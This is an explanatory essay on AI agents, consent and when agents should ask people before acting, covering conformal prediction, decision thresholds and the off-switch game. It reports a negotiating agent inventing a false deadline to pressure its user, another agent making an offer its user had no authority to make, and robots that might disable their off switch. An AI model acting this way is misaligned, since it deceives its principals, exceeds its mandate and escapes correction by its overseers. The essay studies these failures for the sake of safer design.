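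Whether a risk passes the test may depend on whether objections are weighed before or after anyone is harmed. Suppose a fleet of cars exposes each of ten million people to a one-in-a-million chance of death in a year. Beforehand, each person can object only to a tiny risk, and cheaper and safer travel could outweigh that objection. But about ten of them will probably die, and a person who dies has as strong an objection as anyone can have. Philosophers who follow Scanlon disagree about which of these objections counts. If it is the objection of a person who dies, much ordinary driving may fail the test.

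People can also let representatives decide, such as a city council that licenses a fleet of autonomous cars after a public hearing. Representatives can study evidence that few pedestrians would read, and voters can remove them. But the council can approve the cars over a resident's objection, and visitors from other towns have no vote in its elections. Representatives also need a mandate from the people they represent, so a company does not obtain cyclists' consent by inviting a few of them to a meeting, though it does learn something useful about cycling.

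Public rules, such as speed limits and safety standards, apply to everyone and tell people in advance what to expect, but people can't opt out of them. John Locke argued that people tacitly consent to a country's laws by living there, and some would say that people likewise consent to traffic rules by using the roads. Singh reports Hanna Pitkin's reply to Locke that this makes consent meaningless, because the same laws then govern those who consent and those who don't. For Pitkin, what matters is whether the government is morally good enough to deserve obedience. By the same reasoning, a pedestrian who crosses the road has not agreed to anything, and the traffic rules have to be defended on their merits.

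Finally, the people who gain could pay those they harm. Compensation suits small financial losses, and an insurer can pay it without knowing in advance who the victims will be. It works less well for a published hospital picture and does not work for a death. It also comes after the harm, so a person who would never have accepted the harm for that amount can no longer refuse.

The victim must also know whom to ask. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring records, but only one clearly showed a way to challenge an agent's action and only two clearly showed a way to recover from it. Companies may have procedures that they don't publish, but Ben couldn't use one he didn't know about. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that people in his position need to know at least what the agent did to them,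 on whose authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected.

### The tunnel problem

Jason Millar, writing in The Conversation, imagines a driverless car on a single-lane mountain road, about to enter a narrow tunnel. A child runs across the road and falls in the car's path. The car can hit the child, or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar thinks designers usually ask how the car should react and neglect who should decide.

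Millar argues that the passenger should decide, because the choice is in effect an end-of-life decision and medical ethics generally leaves such decisions to the person they directly concern. A doctor may recommend chemotherapy, but the patient chooses whether to have it. Millar also sees no single right answer to the tunnel case. He therefore calls it paternalism by design when a designer picks one answer for every car, since the pick is arbitrary and is imposed on passengers who may hold different values.

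The comparison with medicine fails because a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks mainly her own life. In the tunnel, the choice directly concerns the child as much as the passenger, but the child has no say in it. By Millar's own reasoning both should decide, which is impossible if they want different things. Unlike the child, the passenger also chose to travel by car and benefits from the journey.

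The objection is stronger when the owner's choice becomes a setting. A car has no time to consult anyone in the last second before a crash, so the owner would have to choose in advance, and the choice would apply to every journey. If she selects "always protect the people in the car", she shifts some risk onto every pedestrian and cyclist the car meets, without asking any of them. Even "always swerve", which may seem to risk only the owner, also endangers any passengers, such as her daughter.

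Part of Millar's case still holds. He observes that doctors accommodate their patients' autonomy "within reason", and a similar limit could apply to cars. A public rule could set how much danger a car may impose on people outside it. An adult travelling alone could choose to accept more danger than the rule requires in order to spare others, since she would be waiving only her own rights, but she could not choose to impose more danger on the child than the rule allows.

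The lack of a uniquely right answer also doesn't show that individuals should choose. Neither side of the road is uniquely right to drive on, but a common rule works far better than letting each driver choose. The tunnel case is harder because the rule determines who dies, and a government that sets it owes people reasons. Programming the car to weigh several moral theories wouldn't remove the need for reasons, since someone would still have to choose the weights.

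### When several people's agents deal with each other

Suppose Ben also has an agent, and Alice's agent asks it about the pictures. This could spare Alice and Ben a long exchange of messages, and it could let an agent ask people it would otherwise never contact. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that agents acting for several people will need procedures for group consent and negotiation, and that it remains unclear whose consent should be required when an action affects bystanders.

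One procedure requires every user to confirm the result. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), two agents divide firewood, food and water between their users, and a tentative deal becomes final once both users have consented. This rule is meant to stop either agent from binding its user alone, but an agent can still distort its user's answer. One agent invented a two-minute time limit and told its user that it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within that time. The user now had to object to stop the deal instead of approving it, and even an explicit yes would have failed the test of honesty for valid consent because the deadline was false.

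Without such a step, an agent may give away things its user has no right to give. *Trilemma* (2026) reports a simulation in which workers' agents negotiated over who would take on which tasks. In one run, Carol's agent offered a colleague a place in the steering group's meetings, and the colleague's agent accepted. Carol was not a member of the steering group, and her agent had not checked whether she could make that offer. She learned of it only in the final report, where her agent invited her to "ratify or claw back". Carol could still withdraw the offer, but only by breaking a promise made in her name, and nobody had asked the steering group. This happened once, with one model, so it shows that delegation can fail in this way but not how often it does.

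The limits on a permission can also be lost as it passes between agents. *Anumati* (2026) points out that authentication, by which one agent proves to another that it may use a service, does not settle whether it may store the result or share it with a third agent. If Ben shares a picture with Alice's agent only so that she can choose a crop, the agents would have to attach that limit to the picture and check it at each handover. Chen and colleagues found no method in the studies they reviewed that had been shown to reliably stop an invalid approval from leading to a consequential action.

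Even when every agent reports its user's wishes accurately, those wishes may conflict. Researchers studied this problem in photo sharing before the current generation of agents. *Uncertainty-aware Personal Assistant for Making Personalized Privacy Decisions* (2022) describes SoSharP, which recommends a sharing policy and moves to a second round unless everyone accepts it. This gives anyone who refuses another chance to be heard, but further rounds can also wear people down.

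*An explainable assistant for multiuser privacy* (Mosca and Such, 2022) presents ELVIRA, a system designed to find a compromise between the people affected by a shared picture. Each person's agent scores every possible audience by multiplying how much its user would gain or lose from that audience by how well the audience fits the user's values. The uploader's agent then adds up the scores. The options include showing some people only an edited version, for example with part of the picture blurred. In simulations and two user studies, ELVIRA balanced gains and values better than earlier methods, and its explained recommendations satisfied users more.

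An option can have the highest total score without everyone affected consenting to it. Suppose a public page scores 6 for Alice, 5 for her friend Chloe and −8 for Ben, while a page for friends only scores 1, 1 and 0. The public page has the higher total, 3 against 2, although Ben strongly opposes it. ELVIRA only recommends, so Alice can still respect his refusal, but she is then relying on his answer rather than the total.

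In *PACCART* (Di Scala and Yolum, 2023), the agents argue instead. The agent that opens the dispute has to defend its proposal, the sides take turns adding arguments, and a side that cannot or will not continue loses. Since the reasons may also be private, an agent can sort its arguments into levels and reveal the most sensitive ones last. Before moving to each new level, it decides at random whether to continue, with a probability that reflects how much its user wants to protect.

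An agent with four levels and a 75 per cent chance of continuing each time has a 0.75³, or about 42 per cent, chance of using its last level. For users who are strongly motivated to protect their privacy, Di Scala and Yolum set the chance of continuing at 25 per cent, which reduces the chance of using the last level to 0.25³, or under 2 per cent. So if Ben's only good argument is that he was seriously ill, his agent will probably concede before using it. He keeps the diagnosis private but may lose control of the picture. Di Scala and Yolum accept that such users may prefer to lose some disputes. They report from simulations and a user study that PACCART significantly increased users' trust.

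If Ben's actual consent were required, he could refuse without giving a reason, and his illness would never come up. Both ELVIRA and PACCART also assume that each person involved already has an agent. The stranger behind Ben in the photograph has none, so Alice's agent would have to blur the stranger's face or leave the picture out.

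## What kinds of doubt a system can have and detect

An agent asks Alice or Ben a question only when something in the system marks the case as doubtful. Doubt here means that the information the system holds leaves more than one answer open; it does not refer to a feeling. The system detects doubt when a measurement of its own outputs, or a rule in the surrounding program, flags the case. Four kinds of doubt matter for permission, and each calls for a different question.

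| Doubt about | In the album | A question that fits | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Does the backup contain the 300 duplicates? | "Do you keep copies anywhere else?" | Alice, if she knows; otherwise a test of the backup |
| What the user meant | Does "tidy" include deleting? | "Shall I remove the spares or just group them?" | Alice |
| What is right | Is it unkind to show Ben asleep with his mouth open? | "What would you think of a friend who posted this?" | Nobody by simply deciding, though people's reactions are evidence |
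| Authority | May the agent publish pictures of Ben? | "May I publish these pictures of you?" | Ben |

One answer rarely settles more than one of these doubts, so it matters which one the agent has, and a single confidence figure doesn't show that. An agent that is 60 per cent confident in "publish" may be unsure what "tidy" means or whether Ben agrees, and it would need to ask a different person in each case.

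Alice cannot settle some of these doubts. She can't give Ben's permission, she may be wrong about the backup, and the page may be unkind to Ben even if she allows it. She may not have meant anything about the blurred pictures, because she may never have thought about them before the agent asked, in which case the question prompts her to make a decision instead of reporting one.

More information would not always help either. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division between uncertainty that more data would reduce and uncertainty that generally remains however much data there is. Whether a stranger will copy Ben's picture next month is uncertainty of the second kind. The paper also says that an agent's tools and surroundings add uncertainty that nobody can estimate by examining the model. For example, if the backup service reports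 success after a failure, the agent's outputs will not look doubtful.

### Stated confidence and repeated answers

The simplest measurement is to ask the model how sure it is, say from 0 to 100. The figure is useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80 per cent of the actions it rates at 80, for example, should be correct. This method works with any model, but the figure is only more generated text. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence late in long ones.

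Good calibration at each step would still not show how likely the whole task is to succeed. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and is right 98 per cent of the time at each. If its errors are independent, it completes all 20 correctly about 67 per cent of the time. If the errors at every step fall in the same 2 per cent of runs, it succeeds 98 per cent of the time. If no run contains more than one error, it succeeds only 60 per cent of the time. Each step depends on the agent's earlier outputs, so independence is a poor assumption.

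A developer can instead put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and count how often each answer appears. If seven out of ten replies propose moving Alice's duplicates to the bin and three propose deleting them permanently, the agent has reason to ask. The program should compare what the replies mean, since "bin the spares" and "move duplicates to the trash" are the same answer. Repeating the question takes more computing, and it measures only how consistent the model is, so it won't reveal an error the model makes every time, such as misreading "tidy" in the same way in all ten replies.

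### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction converts a model's confidences, even unreliable ones, into a short list of options with a known error rate. Suppose a developer collects 99 earlier requests similar to Alice's as calibration cases, and people mark the right next step for each. For each case, the model divides its confidence among several possible steps, and the developer records a score of one minus the confidence it gave to the right step. A score near 0 means the model gave the right step high confidence, and a score near 1 means it gave that step almost none.

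The developer wants the list to omit the right step in at most 10 per cent of new cases. She takes the 90th smallest of the 99 scores, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. (With *N* cases and an error target of *ε*, the position is (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up.) If that score is 0.7, the agent keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

When Alice makes her request, the model assigns a confidence of 0.45 to moving the duplicates to the bin, 0.38 to deleting them permanently, 0.12 to putting them in a folder and 0.05 to something else. Two options reach 0.3, so the agent asks which she wants. If the confidences had been 0.85, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02, only one option would have reached 0.3 and the agent would have acted. With 0.28, 0.27, 0.25 and 0.20, no option would reach 0.3, and the agent should ask again.

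The guarantee depends on the new case resembling the old ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, ignoring ties. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, and so no higher than the 90th smallest old score. In that case, the right option has a confidence of at least 0.3 and stays on the list. The guarantee doesn't require accurate confidences. If the model often gave right steps a low confidence, the cut-off would be looser, so the agent would keep more options and ask more often.

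However, the guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose the agent always keeps the right option for the 95 per cent of requests that concern sunsets, but never keeps it for the 5 per cent that concern pictures of other people. Its error rate is then 5 per cent, well within the target, even though it fails in every case where somebody else's rights are at stake.

### KnowNo and later results

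In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied conformal prediction to robots that plan with language models, in a system called KnowNo. In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among the five in a multiple-choice question, and the probability it assigns to each letter serves as its confidence in that option. If more than one option passes a cut-off, the robot shows those options to a person, who chooses one or stops the robot.

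The robot did better with help, but it needed a lot of it. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85 per cent, KnowNo arrived at a right plan in 87 per cent of trials, against 62 per cent without any help. It asked in 67 per cent of trials. A simpler method, which added up the model's raw confidences until they passed a set total, reached the same success rate but asked in 81 per cent. The guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out, and the robot actually completed only 76 per cent of the tasks. In a second experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences it knew only in part. KnowNo asked for help at 58 per cent of steps, and at least once in 92 per cent of trials. (Whether so many questions are worth their cost is a separate matter.)

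The counting argument does not hold across the several steps of that sorting task, because what the robot sees at one step depends on what it did before. Ren and colleagues solved this by treating a whole sequence of steps as one case and scoring it by the lowest confidence the model gave to any of the right steps, so the guarantee applies to the complete task. When they replaced the model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two letters of the multiple-choice question, the system still met the target in tests without a physical robot, but only by asking for help in 86 per cent of cases.

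Later work has tried to make systems ask fewer questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planning model so that fewer options pass the conformal prediction cut-off, and reports smaller sets of options and fewer requests for help than earlier methods.

The assumption that new cases resemble the old ones has proved harder to satisfy. This assumption is called exchangeability, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same when the cases are reordered. A system can break the assumption by changing its own behaviour, since different actions may lead to different cases. An ordinary change of task also breaks it, for example if a developer calibrates an agent on holiday albums and Alice then gives it her scanned medical letters.

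*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) reports that two models that classify network traffic were still 77 to 78 per cent accurate on a new dataset, but their conformal sets never contained the right answer. The models had been very confident on the old data, so the cut-off for including an answer was strict, and almost nothing on the new data met it. As a result, between 96 and 100 per cent of the sets were empty. The conformal guarantee includes no warning of such a failure, but the empty sets made it detectable. An agent that asks whenever the set is empty would have asked almost every time, which is annoying but safe. One that falls back on its top-ranked option would have been wrong more than a fifth of the time without asking.

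A system can also overestimate its uncertainty. In *Green SARC* (2026), which predicts the cost of agents' work, a threshold set on short conversations covered 98.8 per cent of long ones against a target of 90 per cent, so the system rejected work needlessly. Adjusting the threshold as new results came in brought coverage down to 90.0 per cent. But a system can only adjust this way if it learns the right answer afterwards. Alice's agent can't do so if it acts without asking and she never notices the result.

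Conformal prediction has a more basic limit when the doubt is about permission, because it deals only with the kind of doubt that people resolved when they labelled the calibration cases. If they labelled what each user meant, and "publish" is the only option left, the agent has good evidence of what Alice meant but none about Ben's permission.

### Doubt about what is right

Calibration cases need an agreed right answer, and people may not agree on whether a funny picture of a sleeping friend is acceptable. One response is to represent the disagreement in the system. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that judges sequences of actions by several moral theories. The people who must approve the system, such as its owners, regulators or those it affects, choose the theories and may rank them. A higher-ranked theory overrides a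 lower one, and equal ranks can express doubt about which theory is correct.

Their test is an old dilemma about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin. His neighbour Carla has some, but he has no permission to enter her house and take it. In the simplest version, a new supply arrives in two hours, and Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour he waits, so his chance of surviving is 0.4², or 16 per cent. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 60 per cent chance that both live, a 15 per cent chance that only Hal dies, a 15 per cent chance that only Carla dies, and a 10 per cent chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, the expected value is −8.4 for waiting and −5 for stealing. Stealing is therefore better under a utilitarian theory, which adds up everyone's well-being, but wrong under a theory that forbids all theft.

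When theories have equal rank, the planner uses hypothetical retrospection, a procedure proposed by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. It checks, for every possible outcome of every plan, whether someone looking back could fairly criticise the choice. A criticism counts only if, according to one of the theories, another plan could have ended better and was the better prospect beforehand. If Hal waits and dies, the utilitarian criticism counts, because stealing was the better prospect. For each plan, the planner multiplies the number of criticisms of each outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. Kolker and colleagues call this total the plan's non-acceptability, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest total.

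In a longer version of the story, when Hal's and Carla's welfare ranked equally, the planner had Hal steal, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. When a ban on theft was added at the same rank, Hal still stole, but non-acceptability rose to 0.237. When the ban was replaced with a rule allowing theft with compensation, Hal left as much money as he could, and non-acceptability fell to 0.147. When Carla's welfare ranked above Hal's, Hal had to wait at home.

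If even the best plan has a figure above zero, every plan is open to some criticism, and a designer could treat that as a reason to consult people. The planner uses the figure only to choose a plan. It can recommend only the actions it is given, and in the published scenario Hal can wait, search, steal or leave money, but he can't ask Carla. Kolker and colleagues expect the method's running time to grow exponentially and recommend it for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

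Researchers have tested whether language models show moral doubt even though they don't come with a list of theories. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people on choices between two patients who need the same kidney. The patients were described by age, number of dependent children and number of drinks per day before diagnosis. In nine of the 14 pairs the patients differed in only one of these, and the other five pairs required a trade-off. Each model answered the whole set 60 times. People went against the majority's choice in 17.31 per cent of their answers, compared with 0.24 to 6.19 per cent for the eight models with published figures.

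A model can disagree with the majority without being undecided, so the researchers also let the models choose to flip a coin. In the earlier experiment that supplied the scenarios, reported in *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), 62 people were given this option and chose it for 275 of 930 answers, or about 30 per cent. The models rarely chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often, but still much less than people. Indecision remained uncommon when the option was worded differently, for example as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information".

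People who choose the coin are not always evenly torn between the patients. McElfresh and colleagues made another 60 people choose a patient every time, and 83 per cent of their answers went to the more popular one. If people chose the coin only when they had no preference, dividing the coin flips equally between the patients should give about the same share, but it gives 77 per cent. Some people apparently lean towards one patient and still don't want to be the one who decides. Psychologists have found that people often do not want to "play god" in such cases. A confidence score would measure how strongly someone leans but not their reluctance to decide, which may be the better reason to hand over a decision.

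A forced answer can hide hesitation. In the interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), one participant had to choose between a patient who had a dependant and ten years to live and another who had no dependants and twenty years to live. The participant called the choice "really difficult" and finally chose the second patient because of the extra years. Anyone who saw only the answer would see a clear preference for longer life.

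Training can make models express indecision, but not necessarily in the right cases. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The models never expressed indecision before training, but often did afterwards. More than 60 per cent of their undecided answers came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person was undecided. An agent with this fault would interrupt Alice to ask about sunset pictures and publish the hospital picture without asking. The evidence is limited because the models date from 2024 and 2025, the choices were hypothetical, and the participants came mostly from Western, educated populations.

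Models that answer decisively may still recognise the competing considerations. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) used 100 dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis should include. When three leading models discussed the dilemmas freely, their answers earned between 68 and 72 per cent of the available marks. When the same models wrote their own checklists, they covered between 83.6 and 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' points. This doesn't show that the models weigh the points well, because covering many points is easier in a list than in an argument, and an AI judge did the marking. But it suggests that a designer should have an agent list the objections to publishing before it chooses, instead of expecting them to appear in its answer.

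### Confident error

All these measurements rely on the system's own outputs, so they can all fail at once when it is confident but wrong. Suppose the model gives publishing the album a probability of 0.97 because most people in its training data who tidied an album then shared it. It states high confidence and repeats the same answer ten times, and only one option passes the conformal cut-off. Ren and colleagues found cases like this, in which the model never chose the right option across 20 prompts with different examples.

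Conformal prediction limits how often a model is confidently wrong but does not prevent it. With 99 calibration cases and a 10 per cent error target, ten cases in which the model gave the right step no confidence would raise the 90th-lowest score, which sets the cut-off, to 1. The agent would then keep every option and always ask. Nine or fewer such cases can all fall within the permitted error. These are the worst errors to permit, because when a single wrong option passes the cut-off, the agent acts without asking and nobody sees the option first. When several wrong options pass, the agent shows them to a person, who can stop it.

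A developer can set a stricter target for dangerous actions, but an error rate of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999 calibration cases. With fewer, the formula makes the agent keep every option. Ren and colleagues labelled 400 cases in one and a half to four hours, so collecting enough is practical for common requests but much harder for rare ones, such as publishing a picture of somebody in hospital.

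Asking a second model is cheaper, but both models may make the same mistake. In several disputed kidney cases, most of the models that Dickerson and colleagues tested preferred the patient whom most people had not chosen, so agreement among models would have been misleading. Changing irrelevant details of the question to see whether the answer changes works better for some models. When the researchers swapped the order of the two patients, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preference in 36 per cent of the pairs and GPT-4o in 7 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was consistent in every pair, though this does not show that its preferences were right.

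The agent could also ask about a random sample of the actions it is sure of. If 2 per cent of all such actions are wrong, about 150 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. If the agent asks about one action in 20, it will take 3,000 actions to reach 150 checks. A developer with many users would therefore find the pattern quickly, but Alice on her own probably never would. Random checks can show how often a system is confidently wrong, but most of the pictures it wrongly publishes will be public before anyone looks.

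Only a fixed trigger, with which the surrounding program can hold listed actions until a person approves them, stops the individual act even if the model gives it 0.97. The trigger must not depend on the model's judgement of which actions are irreversible, because a model that is wrong about publishing may be wrong about that too. It must also send the request to someone who can settle the doubt, and Alice can't if she shares the agent's false belief about the backup.

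A trigger that covers only the publishing tool will also miss pictures published another way. If Alice once shared a folder called "Best of" with a public link, the agent can publish Ben's picture just by moving it there. A better rule would compare who can see each picture before and after the action, which ordinary software can check without estimating what Alice wants.

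## How to work out whether to ask

An agent can decide whether to ask by weighing the interruption against the risk of making a mistake. Alice's agent can do this if it can estimate how likely she is to want the 300 duplicates deleted. Horvitz (1999) set out a method in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* and built it into LookOut, a program that read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted an appointment, or drafted one without asking.

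### The two thresholds

The method assigns a value to every combination of what the agent does and what the user wants. Suppose Alice gains 10 points if the agent permanently deletes duplicate pictures she wants gone, and loses 100 if she wanted to keep them. Doing nothing scores 0, and being asked a question loses her 2 points, whatever she answers. These numbers are invented, and we assume for now that Alice always answers correctly. If *p* is the probability that she wants the deletion, the options compare as follows.

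| The agent's choice | Alice wants the deletion | She doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 10 − 2 = 8 | −2 | 10*p* − 2 |
| Delete | 10 | −100 | 110*p* − 100 |

Asking beats doing nothing when 10*p* − 2 > 0, which means *p* is above 0.20. Asking beats deleting when 10*p* − 2 > 110*p* − 100, which means *p* is below 0.98. The agent should therefore do nothing below 0.20, ask between 0.20 and 0.98, and delete without asking above 0.98. An agent that is 90 per cent sure should still ask, because asking gains 7 points on average and deleting loses 1.

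More generally, if a correct action gains *b* points, a mistake loses *h* and a question loses *c*, asking is best when *p* lies between *c*/*b* and 1 − *c*/*h*. If Alice could easily replace the pictures, so that a mistake lost only 5 points, the upper limit would fall to 1 − 2/5, or 0.60. The lower limit would stay at 0.20 because it doesn't depend on the harm. If a question loses too many points, no value of *p* makes asking best. This happens above about 9 points when a mistake loses 100, and above about 3.3 points when a mistake loses 5.

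The limits depend on the situation. In Horvitz's examples, an unwanted action is more disruptive to a user who is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer before acting. A user in a hurry loses more if the program fails to help, so it can act on weaker evidence. Questions are also more disruptive when the user is concentrating. If a question means a loss of 5 points for Alice while she is working, the agent should ask only when the probability is between 0.50 and 0.95.

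LookOut's users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that a threshold set directly still implies values for the outcomes. If Alice tells the agent to delete without asking only when it is 99.9 per cent sure, and she counts a question as a loss of 2 points, she is treating a wrong deletion as a loss of 2/0.001, or 2,000 points, which is 200 times the value of a right one.

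She may not know whether that figure is correct, but an error in it changes the upper limit only slightly. Halving the harm from 100 to 50 lowers the limit from 0.98 to 0.96, and doubling it to 200 raises the limit to 0.99. The agent's probabilities are the bigger problem, because the agent has to tell 0.97 from 0.99. If it reports 0.99 in cases where it is right only 90 per cent of the time, it will delete and lose 1 point on average, when asking would have gained 7.

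Horvitz also recommended that an unsure program do less instead of guessing. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week. Alice's agent could move the duplicates to a bin. Suppose this is worth 8 points if she wants them gone, since she still has to empty the bin, and −1 point if she has to take them out again. Its expected value is then 9*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability that she wants them gone. This is higher than the value of asking whenever *p* is below 1. The bin is the best option when *p* is between about 0.11 and 0.98, so on these numbers the agent never needs to ask. Publishing has no equivalent of the bin, though the agent could send the page to Alice alone as a draft.

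The burden of a question also depends on when the agent asks it and whether it is grouped with others. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with longer messages before they accepted help, so LookOut waited longer to offer help with those messages. If the person didn't answer, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, treating silence as a refusal. Alice loses 600 points if an agent asks her about 300 files one at a time, but only 2 if it asks a single question about all of them, provided she gives that question enough attention.

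### When the answer is unreliable

Now suppose Alice still approves every deletion she wants, but also approves 86.4 per cent of those she doesn't want, a rate taken from a study of people's approvals. Asking is then worth 10*p* − 86.4(1 − *p*) − 2, or 96.4*p* − 88.4. It beats doing nothing only when *p* is above 0.917 and beats deleting only when *p* is below 0.853. No probability meets both conditions, so asking is never the best option. The agent should do nothing when *p* is below 0.909 and delete without asking when *p* is above it.

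| Share of unwanted deletions that Alice approves | Asking is best when *p* is between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 and 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.60 and 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.87 and 0.96 |
| 75% | 0.91 and 0.92 |
| 86.4% | never |

Even a 10 per cent rate of wrong approvals raises the lower limit from 0.20 to 0.60. When the agent has good reason to think that Alice doesn't want a deletion, asking her mostly gives her a chance to approve a mistake, so the agent would do better to leave the files alone.

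Asking is never worthwhile if Alice wrongly approves more than 78 per cent of unwanted deletions. An answer is most valuable at *p* = 0.909, where the agent otherwise has no reason to prefer deleting to doing nothing. A perfectly reliable answer is worth 9.1 points there. If Alice catches only 13.6 per cent of the mistakes, her answer is worth 13.6 per cent of that, about 1.2 points, which is less than the 2 points the agent loses by asking.

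The calculation takes Alice's error rate as fixed, but a designer can lower it by showing her the pictures or asking less often. If that fails, moving files to a bin protects her without relying on her attention. Both options are better than removing the question and letting the agent delete whenever it is 91 per cent sure. But a designer who assumes that an approval button makes deletion safe is using the first row of the table, when the last may be closer to the truth.

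### Handing over the decision

Computer scientists who work on *learning to defer* compare the system with the person in each case. The system hands over a decision when its own expected loss is greater than the person's expected loss plus the cost of asking:

*L*(system) > *L*(person) + *c*

Loss here means how much worse an outcome is than the outcome of the best choice. If Alice's agent deletes, its expected loss is 100(1 − *p*), and if it does nothing, its expected loss is 10*p* in missed benefit. It would choose the option with the smaller expected loss. If Alice never makes mistakes, her loss is 0, so the agent should hand over when that smaller loss is above 2, which is when *p* is between 0.20 and 0.98, the limits already derived.

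The rule also covers cases in which the person and the system are good at different things. Suppose we deduct 100 points for any mistake about a picture, whether the agent or Alice makes it, and 2 points for each question. The agent is wrong about 30 per cent of sentimental pictures, such as the blurred one from the dinner, and Alice is wrong about 2 per cent. The expected loss is 30 points if the agent decides and 4 if it asks her (2 for her mistakes and 2 for the question), so it should ask. With near-identical sunsets, the agent is wrong 1 per cent of the time and Alice, who has already looked at 200 of them, is wrong 3 per cent of the time. The expected loss is then 1 point if the agent decides and 5 if it asks, so it should decide for itself.

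High doubt alone does not justify handing over a decision. If the agent has a 30 per cent chance of misjudging whether Ben would mind the hospital picture, and Alice has a 35 per cent chance, handing the decision to her makes a mistake more likely. Ben would hardly ever be wrong about whether he minds, so the expected loss from relying on his answer would be close to 0, and the agent should ask him.

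The "learning" means estimating both error rates from past cases that record the correct answer and the person's answer. A hospital that wants software to pass difficult scans to radiologists may have thousands of such records. Alice's agent has almost none, because nobody has recorded when Alice was wrong about her own photographs. Her error rate would also change as the agent sent her more pictures, so the estimate would be outdated as soon as the agent relied on it.

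In a task with many steps, the agent must also consider whether an answer could still make a difference. Lin and colleagues argue that an agent should look at what would change if someone intervened now, which they call the intervention advantage, as well as how likely the task is to fail. If the photo service is down, the agent will probably fail whatever Alice replies, so asking her wastes her time. If the agent is about to move pictures into a publicly shared folder, the chance of failure may be small, but asking could prevent it only if the agent asks before moving them.

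### The off-switch game

LookOut asked the user because its designer had programmed thresholds into it. An agent that plans its own actions might find that it scores better by not asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when such an agent would have a reason to let a person stop it.

In the game, a robot has an action in mind and three choices. It can act immediately, bypassing the person, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Being off is worth 0. The argument for waiting has five premises:

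1. The robot aims at whatever is good for the person and has no other goal.
2. It is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad for her.
3. She allows the action if it is good for her and stops it if it is bad.
4. Her decision is the only further evidence the robot can get.
5. Waiting for her costs nothing.

Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and is better if the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad result.

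Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +40 or −60. Acting is worth −10 on average (half of 40 minus half of 60), and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a person who judges perfectly, she allows the action when it is worth +40 and stops it when it is worth −60, so waiting is worth 20 on average.

The value of waiting depends on each premise. If the robot's goal were to tidy as many pictures as possible, a refusal would only get in its way. If it were certain that the action was worth +40, it would gain nothing by waiting. If the person pressed the switch at random, her decision would carry no information, and waiting would be worth some average of acting and switching off, which is never more than the better of the two. The model leaves out the inconvenience of a question, but this is easy to include. An inconvenience of 2 would reduce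 the value of waiting from 20 to 18.

The least realistic premise is that she judges perfectly. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth half of 40(1 − *e*) minus half of 60*e*, or 20 − 50*e*. This is above 0 only when *e* is below 0.4, so if she errs more often, the robot should switch itself off without consulting her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not show the child an off switch.

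For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², they derive a general formula:

advantage of waiting = *σ*² × *R* − |*μ*| × *C*

*R* measures how closely the person's decisions follow the action's real value, and *C* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty therefore gives the robot a reason to wait only to the extent that her decisions follow what is good for her. The more strongly the robot favours one choice, the more it expects to lose when she overrules it for no good reason.

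Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants, so that it always waits, leads it to propose worse actions. The loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

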